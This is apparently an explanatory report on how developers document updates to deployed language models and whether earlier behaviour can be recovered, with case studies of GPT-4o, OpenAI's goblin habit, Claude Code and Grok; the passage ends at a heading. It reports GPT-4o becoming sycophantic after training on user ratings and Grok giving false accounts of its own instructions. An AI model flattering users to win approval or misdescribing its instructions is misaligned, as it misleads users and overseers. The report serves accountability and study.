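# Documentation of AI Model Updates and the Recoverability of Earlier Behaviour

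## What counts as a model update, and what would it mean to recover earlier behaviour?

An AI model update is any change to a model already in use, or to the software around it, that can alter how the model responds. Developers of large language models, the technology behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, often train a model further, rewrite its standing instructions, or release a new version under an old name, and they eventually switch old versions off. Public documentation of these changes ranges from a detailed record to one line in a changelog to nothing.

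The record matters because people still rely on claims about the old version. A safety test from January describes the system as it was in January, and a scientist who ran an experiment on a commercial model may find a year later that nobody can repeat it. Whether anyone can explain the change or recover the earlier behaviour depends on what the developer wrote down and what it kept. It also depends on what "recover" means, since people use the word in at least four ways.

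### How training produces a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn input into output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes each weight as the strength of one connection between two simple processing units. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its output is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers don't choose the individual values, so they can't explain a behaviour by looking up a line of code, which is a large part of why the training history matters.

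In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of general information but makes a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on a narrower set of examples, such as well-written replies to users' questions.

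In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses, a scoring process rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that each adjustment changes the responses the model produces next, so an error in the scoring can carry into later rounds. A reinforcement learning run is therefore harder to reconstruct than supervised fine-tuning, where the training examples are saved in a file from the start.

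Updates rarely repeat pretraining. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It took a pretrained base model, applied supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (together, "post-training"), and combined many small changes that it had tested individually. It had released five major updates of this kind in about a year. If each update starts again from the base model, as the description suggests, the newer version never contained the older one's post-training, which would matter to anyone hoping to find traces of the older version in it.

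Training software saves copies of a model's weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Some checkpoints contain only the weights, which are enough to run the model. Others also contain what is needed to resume training exactly where it stopped, typically the training algorithm's internal running totals and its position in the data. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a suite of research language models released with 386 of these fuller checkpoints and the order of the training data, so that outsiders can test a model at any of these points or continue training it from there. Commercial developers publish nothing like this for their closed models.

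### The layers of a served system

Users interact with a model's weights only through a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the surface through which people reach it.

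At the model layer, the weights change. The developer may have retrained the model or used distillation, which trains a "student" model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Or it may have quantized the model, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory and money. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so quantization rounds the weights, and rounding billions of them can change the output. The hosting company Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format. Groq, another host, serves the same weights but does not disclose the precision.

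The system layer has more moving parts:

- The system prompt holds standing instructions that the provider places before the user's messages.
- Classifiers screen inputs and outputs and can block them.
- Retrieval fetches documents and adds them to the input.
- Routing decides which of several models answers a request.
- The reasoning budget limits how much intermediate working the model produces before it replies.

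Any of these can change while every weight stays the same. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium. Users soon reported that it felt less intelligent, Anthropic wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Developers who used the same models through the programming interface (API) saw no change.

That last detail belongs to the surface layer. A provider can offer the same model through a chat website with a long system prompt and through an API with none, and can swap models in the middle of a conversation. Companies that resell access add further differences. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the results of testing GPT-5 on one service may not hold on the other.

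People outside a company cannot always tell which layer an update has changed. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in its developer *Changelog* that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster, with unchanged weights. Five weeks later it announced a fix to GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns pictures into something the model can process, and said that image understanding might improve. The model kept the same name, and customers could not tell from the entry whether any weights had changed.

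### One name, several systems

Much of the confusion about updates comes from model names. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a stable name that the provider can switch from one snapshot to another. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under it over nineteen months. Google "hot-swaps" its "latest" aliases with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and Google Cloud offers auto-updated aliases that always point to the newest stable version of Gemini.

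Providers do not use "snapshot" and "alias" consistently. OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a "snapshot" but warns that the underlying model will change regularly, which makes the name an alias in the sense used here. It released or updated `chat-latest` four times between May and August 2026. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* addresses a different source of confusion. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for a dated snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation.

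A snapshot's behaviour can change even if its weights do not. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each identifier but says that request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word from the model's probabilities) can change and produce minor differences in behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes outside monitoring that detected changes under unchanged model names, including GPT-4o on Azure and xAI's Grok 4. A silent update is a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

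Users also lose track of which model version they used. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, searched 74,029 papers on language processing and found 56,359 mentions of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Only 14% of these mentions gave an exact snapshot. For the rest, a reader would have to guess which entry in the provider's records applied, even if those records were complete.

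### What a complete record would hold

A complete record of a model update would let a competent outsider determine what went into the update, what it produced and what the developer then served. It identifies the parent checkpoint (the exact weights from which training began), the data, the training objective and, for reinforcement learning, every reward signal with its relative weight. It also covers code and settings in fine detail. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), for example, includes the versions of the training framework, the communication library and the graphics driver in its list of software dependencies. The record also contains the evaluation results, the system prompt and serving configuration, the date, and the reason for the change.

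The developer also has to record what carries over from the parent model. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, compared pretraining documentation across 24 pairs of successive releases. They counted 38 items that later releases stopped documenting adequately and 28 that they started documenting adequately. Readers therefore have no grounds for assuming that the old data description still applies unless the developer says it does.

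Suppose an invented company, Alder, updates its assistant on 14 April. Its record might look like this.

| Entry | What Alder writes down | Does an outsider normally see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Date and name | 14 April, 09:00: alias `alder-latest` moves from snapshot `alder-3-0302` to `alder-3-0414` | Often the date, less often both snapshots |
| Reason | Users complain that answers are too long | Sometimes, in a sentence |
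| Parent checkpoint | `alder-3-base`, final pretraining checkpoint, with checksum | No |
| Data | 40,000 example conversations, 6,000 of them new and chosen for short answers | No |
| Objective and reward signals | Correctness 0.5, user approval 0.3, brevity 0.2 (before: correctness 0.7, approval 0.3) | No |
| Code and settings | Code version, learning rate, number of steps, random seed, driver versions | No |
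| Evaluation results | Answers 31% shorter, mathematics score down one point | Selected scores, mainly for big launches |
| System prompt | Deletes "Explain your answer thoroughly" | Seldom |
| Serving configuration | 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit, reasoning budget cut by a quarter | Seldom |

The reward line shows why a record needs to include the weight of each signal as well as its name. Suppose the scoring process gives a long answer 0.9 for correctness, 0.7 for approval and 0.2 for brevity, and gives a short answer 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the old weighting, the long answer scores 0.84 and the short one 0.74. Under the new weighting, the short answer scores 0.76 and the long one 0.70, so training now pushes the model towards the less accurate answer.

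Alder's customers see only one line: "Updated `alder-latest`. Answers are now more concise." At least four entries in the table could explain the shorter answers (the new examples, the brevity reward, the deleted sentence, the smaller reasoning budget), and customers can't tell from that line which ones did. Even Alder would have to undo the changes one at a time to learn which mattered. OpenAI's real entry for `chat-latest` on 6 August 2026 is about as uninformative. It contains the date, a note that the name points to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT users, and a recommendation to use a different model in production.

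Developers do keep fuller records in private. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) lists what a speech-recognition project stores for each model it adopts: the source run and timestamp, evaluation results, an identifier for the training corpus, the prompt, the software entry point and a checksum. The project keeps these records in several controlled stores and logs, and the public cannot get them as one bundle. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) makes a similar distinction for its language models. The weights and code are public, while the saved logs and checkpoints that establish how training went are internal evidence.

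Openness helps a great deal, but it does not guarantee a consistent record. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, argues that developers should share the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency, and it does this for its Olmo models. Yet *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the main published weights of one small Ai2 model, OLMo 2 1B, did not match the checkpoint that the documentation suggested. The mismatch was detectable only because Ai2 had published both.

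### Four things called recovery

Restoring the old system means running it again, which requires the old weights, system prompt, classifiers, routing and settings, and software that can still run them. For a closed model, only the provider or a host with its own copy can do this. In April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI returned ChatGPT to the previous version in around 24 hours. OpenAI says in *Deprecations* that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Without such an arrangement, developers cannot run a closed model after shutdown. Dong and colleagues found 1,348 papers in which every closed model used from the three big providers was no longer available.

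Another approach is to recover the old behaviour from the new model, starting from the new weights and using a prompt, a little further training or a direct intervention on the model's internal activity. The night before it began rolling back GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, which partly restored the earlier behaviour without changing the weights. This approach requires access to the new model and independent evidence of the old behaviour to compare the result with. It is more likely to succeed if the update suppressed the behaviour but left the internal representations behind it in place than if it erased them. A good imitation is weak evidence by itself that the old behaviour survived the update, because enough new training can teach a model to imitate almost anything.

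Recovering old weights from later ones means solving θ_new = θ_old + Δ for θ_old, where Δ is everything that training changed. Someone who has only θ_new knows one of the three numbers at each position, so infinitely many values of θ_old fit. Extra constraints can narrow them down. If three models descend from one parent and hold 0.50, 0.50 and 0.62 at the same position, and each round of fine-tuning changed only a few weights, then the parent probably held 0.50. This kind of recovery requires access to weights, usually from several related models, and a justified assumption about the form of Δ, neither of which customers of a closed model have.

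Researchers can establish past behaviour without access to the model if they have saved outputs or test results, together with the prompt, settings, date and snapshot that produced them. A transcript labelled just "ChatGPT" shows only that some system once gave that answer. Researchers also need enough outputs, because models generate text partly at random. If an archive holds twenty independent attempts at a dangerous request and the old model refused them all, its true compliance rate could still have been as high as about 14%, since a model with that rate would refuse all twenty about 5% of the time. If the snapshot is gone, researchers cannot add to an archive that is too small.

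## What did it take to explain known changes in behaviour?

Alder's customers could not tell which of several changes had shortened its answers. Real developers have had similar trouble with their own models, even though they hold nearly all the records. In four incidents between April 2025 and April 2026, a chatbot's behaviour changed conspicuously and the company responsible later published an explanation. Because each company was explaining a fault in its own product, it matters how much of each explanation journalists or users could check.

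### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Users complained at once. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

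Outsiders could only guess why GPT-4o had become sycophantic. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to a system prompt change "that may have caused this". The prompt was a sensible place to look because, unlike a training run, it sometimes leaks. But OpenAI traced the sycophancy to training, and the only prompt change it described was part of the fix.

On 29 April, OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which described adjustments to the model's default personality. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it used people's feedback. Three days later, it published a fuller account. The update had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial in its own test. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down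 ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. People also tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the new signal probably added to the shift.

The update had done well in nearly every test, including OpenAI's fixed evaluation sets and the A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many versions with slightly different recipes, and that the winner, which employees called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

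Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had identified the problem before launch and overruled the people who saw it.

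OpenAI never firmly established the cause, at least in public. It called its conclusion an early assessment, wrote that each change "may have played a part", and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which teams examined HH's ingredients and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. If the ratings were to blame, OpenAI could fix the problem by turning one signal down, but if the changes did harm in combination, a different set could cause the problem again.

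The rollback undid every change at once, so it shows only that something in the update made the flattery worse. The restored version, called GG, was not a clean baseline either. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

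Outsiders found the flattery within two days, but they had no way to discover the ratings signal. On the day of the launch, Altman posted that the update "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI later conceded that its release notes had not included enough information about the changes.

### The goblins, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

Several of OpenAI's models began regularly putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI had better evidence about this problem, and its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed of the four explanations.

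The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look alarming, and OpenAI got no further until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed a bigger increase.

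This time OpenAI broke down its traffic by "personality", a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response under the other settings.

Nerdy's system prompt instructed the model to use playful language, which explained part of the habit. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the task was the same, the difference can't be due to some tasks calling for more goblins. The comparison doesn't show whether the word itself raised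 the score, since an answer might score well for its general playfulness and happen to contain a goblin. That hardly matters for the model's later behaviour, because training makes everything in the rewarded answer more likely, including the creature words.

That left the third of mentions that came from responses without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but when it tracked the habit over the course of training, mentions without the prompt had risen by nearly the same relative proportion. If the rate under Nerdy went from 2% to 6%, say, the rate elsewhere might have gone from 0.02% to 0.06%. OpenAI describes a loop that could spread the habit further:

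1. The Nerdy reward favours playful answers, some of which mention a goblin.
2. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so goblins appear more often in the model's outputs.
3. Developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning on the examples makes the model still more inclined to mention goblins, and the next batch of outputs contains more of them.

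By the third step, the habit no longer depends on the reward that started it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This explains why removing the personality did not fix the problem in the next model. OpenAI retired Nerdy, the setting behind most of the goblins, in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never offered the setting, yet its goblin rate was higher than GPT-5.4's. Retiring a personality removes a system prompt, but it doesn't change any weights or delete examples from the next model's training data. OpenAI later removed the reward signal and filtered out creature words, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. For that model, the company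 relied on an instruction in Codex not to mention the creatures.

Many outsiders learned of the problem from that instruction. Gizmodo quoted it from the Codex prompt but could not determine its purpose, and OpenAI did not answer the site's request for comment. Arena, which lets people compare models' answers, used its own traffic to plot how often creature words appeared across successive GPT models, and confirmed the rise.

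Finding the cause was harder from outside OpenAI. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects guesses made before OpenAI published its explanation. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. This was close, but OpenAI traced the preference to the Nerdy reward and did not mention raters. The post also reports about an hour of attempts to elicit goblins. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and ten conversation openers about fantasy and adventure produced no goblins either. The post treats these results as evidence against a side effect of training on human feedback, and so leaned towards the wrong answer. But a model that mentions goblins in a quarter of its answers would still produce none in ten tries about 6% of the time,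 and one-word answers leave no room for metaphors. Arena had an advantage because it could count words across a large volume of ordinary use.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later reproduced one part of OpenAI's explanation, the spread of a habit from one system prompt to others. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins under a single system prompt, then tested them under others. They measured "narrowness", the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. When they trained Llama under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins 60.1% of the time under that prompt and 50.5% under the others, a narrowness of 9.6 points, so the habit had spread almost everywhere. With training under a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds more like Nerdy, narrowness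 was 61.9 points and the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt.

Earlier training could undo that containment. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins with no system prompt and then again under a different prompt, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. Much of this drop is unsurprising, since the first round had already taught the model the habit outside the second prompt. More tellingly, goblin training with no system prompt also made sycophancy that the model later learned under a particular prompt spread further, with narrowness falling from 20.7 to 7.4. Creature examples in GPT-5.5's general training data might likewise have made other habits harder to contain. However, these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, so they make OpenAI's explanation more plausible but don't test it on the models concerned.

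### Claude Code, March to April 2026

For weeks, users reported that Anthropic's programming assistant had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, whose weights had not changed.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
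| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls the changes overlapping, but only the effort cut and the bug were live at the same time, from 26 March to 7 April. The changes still looked like one broad decline because each affected different people. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and the effort cut did not affect users who had chosen their own effort level, so two programmers using Claude Code on the same afternoon could reasonably have disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

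The bug shows how a change outside the weights can look like a worse model. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can refer back to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume an idle session by clearing the old reasoning once, but the software cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made earlier edits. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored copies of the conversation, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

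These problems got past Anthropic's testing for different reasons. Internal evaluations of the effort cut had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays, but the company misjudged which one its users cared about. The bug got through human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests because it appeared only in stale sessions. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took over a week. One of the experiments changed how the software displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

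The writing instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This procedure, called ablation, gave the most direct evidence for a cause in any of the four cases, though Anthropic wrote that the instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

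Nine days before Anthropic's explanation, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power and was rationing it. Anthropic denied that it degrades its models to serve demand, and pointed out that it had listed the effort cut in its changelog and shown a pop-up. Outsiders could therefore have known about the effort cut from the start, though one user wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had lost about a day's work before noticing it.

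The most serious outside investigation came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. InfoQ reports that she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that from late February into early March, Claude shifted from reading several files before an edit to editing almost immediately. She attributed this shift to a reduction in the model's reasoning.

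Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed part of this on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that the product had stopped displaying the model's reasoning and that transcripts stored locally after that change did not contain it, so an analysis of them would find less reasoning even if the model did just as much. This is a fair objection to any estimate of reasoning based on those transcripts, but it doesn't apply to the change in how Claude read and edited files, which Laurenzo could count directly.

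The three changes in Anthropic's list also do not explain all of the reported decline. Laurenzo's report estimated that reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of them. Cherny said that on 9 February Anthropic had changed the default to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason, and that this generally works better than a fixed budget. Anthropic's later explanation does not mention adaptive thinking as a cause. Laurenzo's estimate for that period may be wrong, or Anthropic's list may be incomplete. Few users can check, because Claude Code deletes old session logs after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting.

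### Grok, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Users and journalists noticed within hours, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour. It stopped the same day, and many of the replies were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

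More than a day later, xAI stated that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change, which bypassed the company's code review, told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This explanation is plausible because the behaviour started suddenly, concerned one subject and vanished quickly. But VentureBeat noted that xAI gave no names and no technical details of the change.

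Grok's own replies were not a reliable explanation of its behaviour, because a language model can generate a statement about its instructions whether or not the statement is true. Some replies said that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real, while its answer to CNBC was a denial of any such programming.

An incident three months earlier, in February, had gone differently because users could read Grok's prompt. People on X noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI co-founder confirmed an employee had added the instruction without approval, and that the company reversed the change. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.

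Published prompts do help attribute changes in behaviour. When users complained in July 2025 that Grok had moved to the right, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, could connect the complaint to a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The prompt history shows the wording of a change, and anyone with access to the same model could run it with and without the new line to find out how much the line matters.

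In the same week, on 7 July, an update to other xAI software inserted outdated instructions into Grok's input, and for 16 hours the bot produced antisemitic posts, among other things. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that a line xAI blamed for the behaviour had never appeared in its published prompts, which the company updated by hand. The repository therefore showed the prompts xAI had chosen to upload, which were not necessarily the ones Grok was running.

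Even an accurate published prompt can be incomplete. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic's published prompts cover its web and mobile apps but not its API, and omit descriptions of the model's tools. A prompt also contains no information about the weights. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control, but nothing xAI has put on GitHub could confirm or refute this.

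### Attributing a behaviour to one change

Developers usually ship several changes together, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. Suppose an old model flatters users in 5% of its answers. Change A alone raises this to 7%, change B alone also raises it to 7%, and the two together raise it to 25%. A developer who tests each change separately sees a rise of two points and may well ignore it. Removing one change at a time from the finished model is also misleading, because removing either lowers the rate by 18 points, so each seems responsible for 90% of the 20-point rise. A developer can split the rise evenly between the changes by convention, but 16 of the 20 points appear only when both changes are present.

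The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of changes. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, and if they are changes to training, each combination needs its own training run. Removing a line from a system prompt requires no training, which probably explains why the only ablation that any of these companies described involved a prompt.

Even a perfect list of differences between two versions can also mislead when the cause is older than both. In a comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the most obvious change related to goblins would have been the removal of the Nerdy personality, which should have made them rarer. The cause was in rewards and generated text from earlier models, so investigators had to trace the history of the training data. Methods that compare the weights of two versions can show where the versions differ, but they can't identify the source of a training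 example on their own.

Outsiders cannot check some of the evidence behind these explanations. The 76.2% figure depends on reward scores that only OpenAI holds, and Anthropic has not published the evaluation that showed the 3% drop. Companies also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to save money and that "latency" was a convenient excuse. The OpenAI and Anthropic accounts admit embarrassing mistakes in some detail, which counts in their favour. xAI's statement about May gives much less detail to assess.

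Outside evidence complicated the official account wherever someone had collected it, as with the Slack channel at OpenAI, Laurenzo's session logs and the line missing from Grok's prompt history. All of it came from leaks, records that users happened to keep, or files a company had chosen to publish. An outsider who wanted to repeat a developer's own tests would first need to know that the model being served is the one the developer evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that none publishes enough to verify this.

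## What do developers disclose when they change a deployed model?

Developers publish much more about a language model at launch than about later changes to it. At launch, they usually release a model card or system card with test results. Afterwards, they publish mainly changelogs, release notes and lists of retirement dates. Abraham and Bucknall examined both sets of documents and found that they are rarely linked. An outsider can read hundreds of pages of safety results without being able to tell whether they describe the model now in use.

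### Model cards and system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model should come with a model card, a short document describing its intended uses, its limits and its test results. Their template included the model's version and how it differed from earlier versions, so a card could also record updates. Developers later adopted system cards, which also cover the filters and other safeguards around a model.

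Some recent cards compare versions carefully. Abraham and Bucknall point to Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives the change in refusal rates since Gemini 3 Pro, and to xAI's card for Grok 4.1, which corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long and compares the model with earlier Opus models. But developers write these cards for launches, so they may not cover changes to a system prompt or filter made even a week later.

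Developers can also publish these documents late or leave some out. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Google took so long to publish a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report.

Developers may document a change promptly but leave out the reason for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* reports that Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and advertised much better benchmark scores without explaining what had produced them. Many developers started calling the new model Claude 3.6 to avoid confusion. Anthropic had given the two versions separate dated identifiers, so API customers could still tell which one they were using.

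### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

The broadest survey of disclosure is an annual index that researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged and made several others harder. Companies did become less cooperative, with seven of the 23 contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before.

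Developers disclose more about updates than about how many people use a model and what effects it has. They earned only 25% and 29% of the index's available points on those last two subjects, which supports Abraham and Bucknall's claim that disclosure after deployment is especially weak. But the index groups questions about changelogs and version names under "release", where the average was 69%, one of the highest in the survey. All 13 developers published a changelog, and seven disclosed a protocol for naming and retiring versions.

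A developer can earn the changelog point without explaining much, since the point depends on whether a changelog exists. Disclosure can also get worse, as it did in Amazon's answers on version protocols. In 2024 Amazon told the researchers that it would notify customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate. A year later it said that it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models, although its hosting service, Bedrock, labels each model with a lifecycle stage.

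### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined the contents of the changelogs and cards more closely with their Silent Updates Scorecard. They applied its 29 questions to nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The questions cover version names, changelogs, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility, outside monitoring and whether a provider's chatbot and API can be matched. Four more questions apply to seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock and Replicate.

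The evidence came from public documents and ordinary API access. For each score, the researchers saved the source, the date and the relevant passage, producing more than 270 rows. Where current documents were insufficient or had changed, they used archived copies up to a year old. If every provider scored zero on a question, they searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score. This check should have caught unsupported scores, but it doesn't show how often a second person scoring from scratch would have disagreed. The scores also measure only what outsiders can see, so a company may keep excellent internal records and still get a zero.

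The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Meta's API was open only to preview or waitlisted customers for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check. Cohere scored 22 but had the highest percentage, because two of the questions did not apply to it, as it has no comparable chatbot.

The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

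| What the provider publishes | Number of providers |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers containing a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of identifiers that stay fixed to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
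| The exact snapshot used in its safety evaluation | 1 of 9, partly |
| The exact snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

Most providers name their versions and most publish safety results, but they seldom publish the information needed to link a result to a specific version. The low scores are therefore not a sign that providers skip safety testing.

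The changelogs are most complete on launches and prices, and much less complete on changes in the behaviour of models that customers already use. Abraham and Bucknall report that fewer than half of the providers document such changes version by version, though they give the number as four in the text and three in the score beside it. Of the seven providers with a chatbot, only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers.

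### Following GPT-5 from its system card to the API

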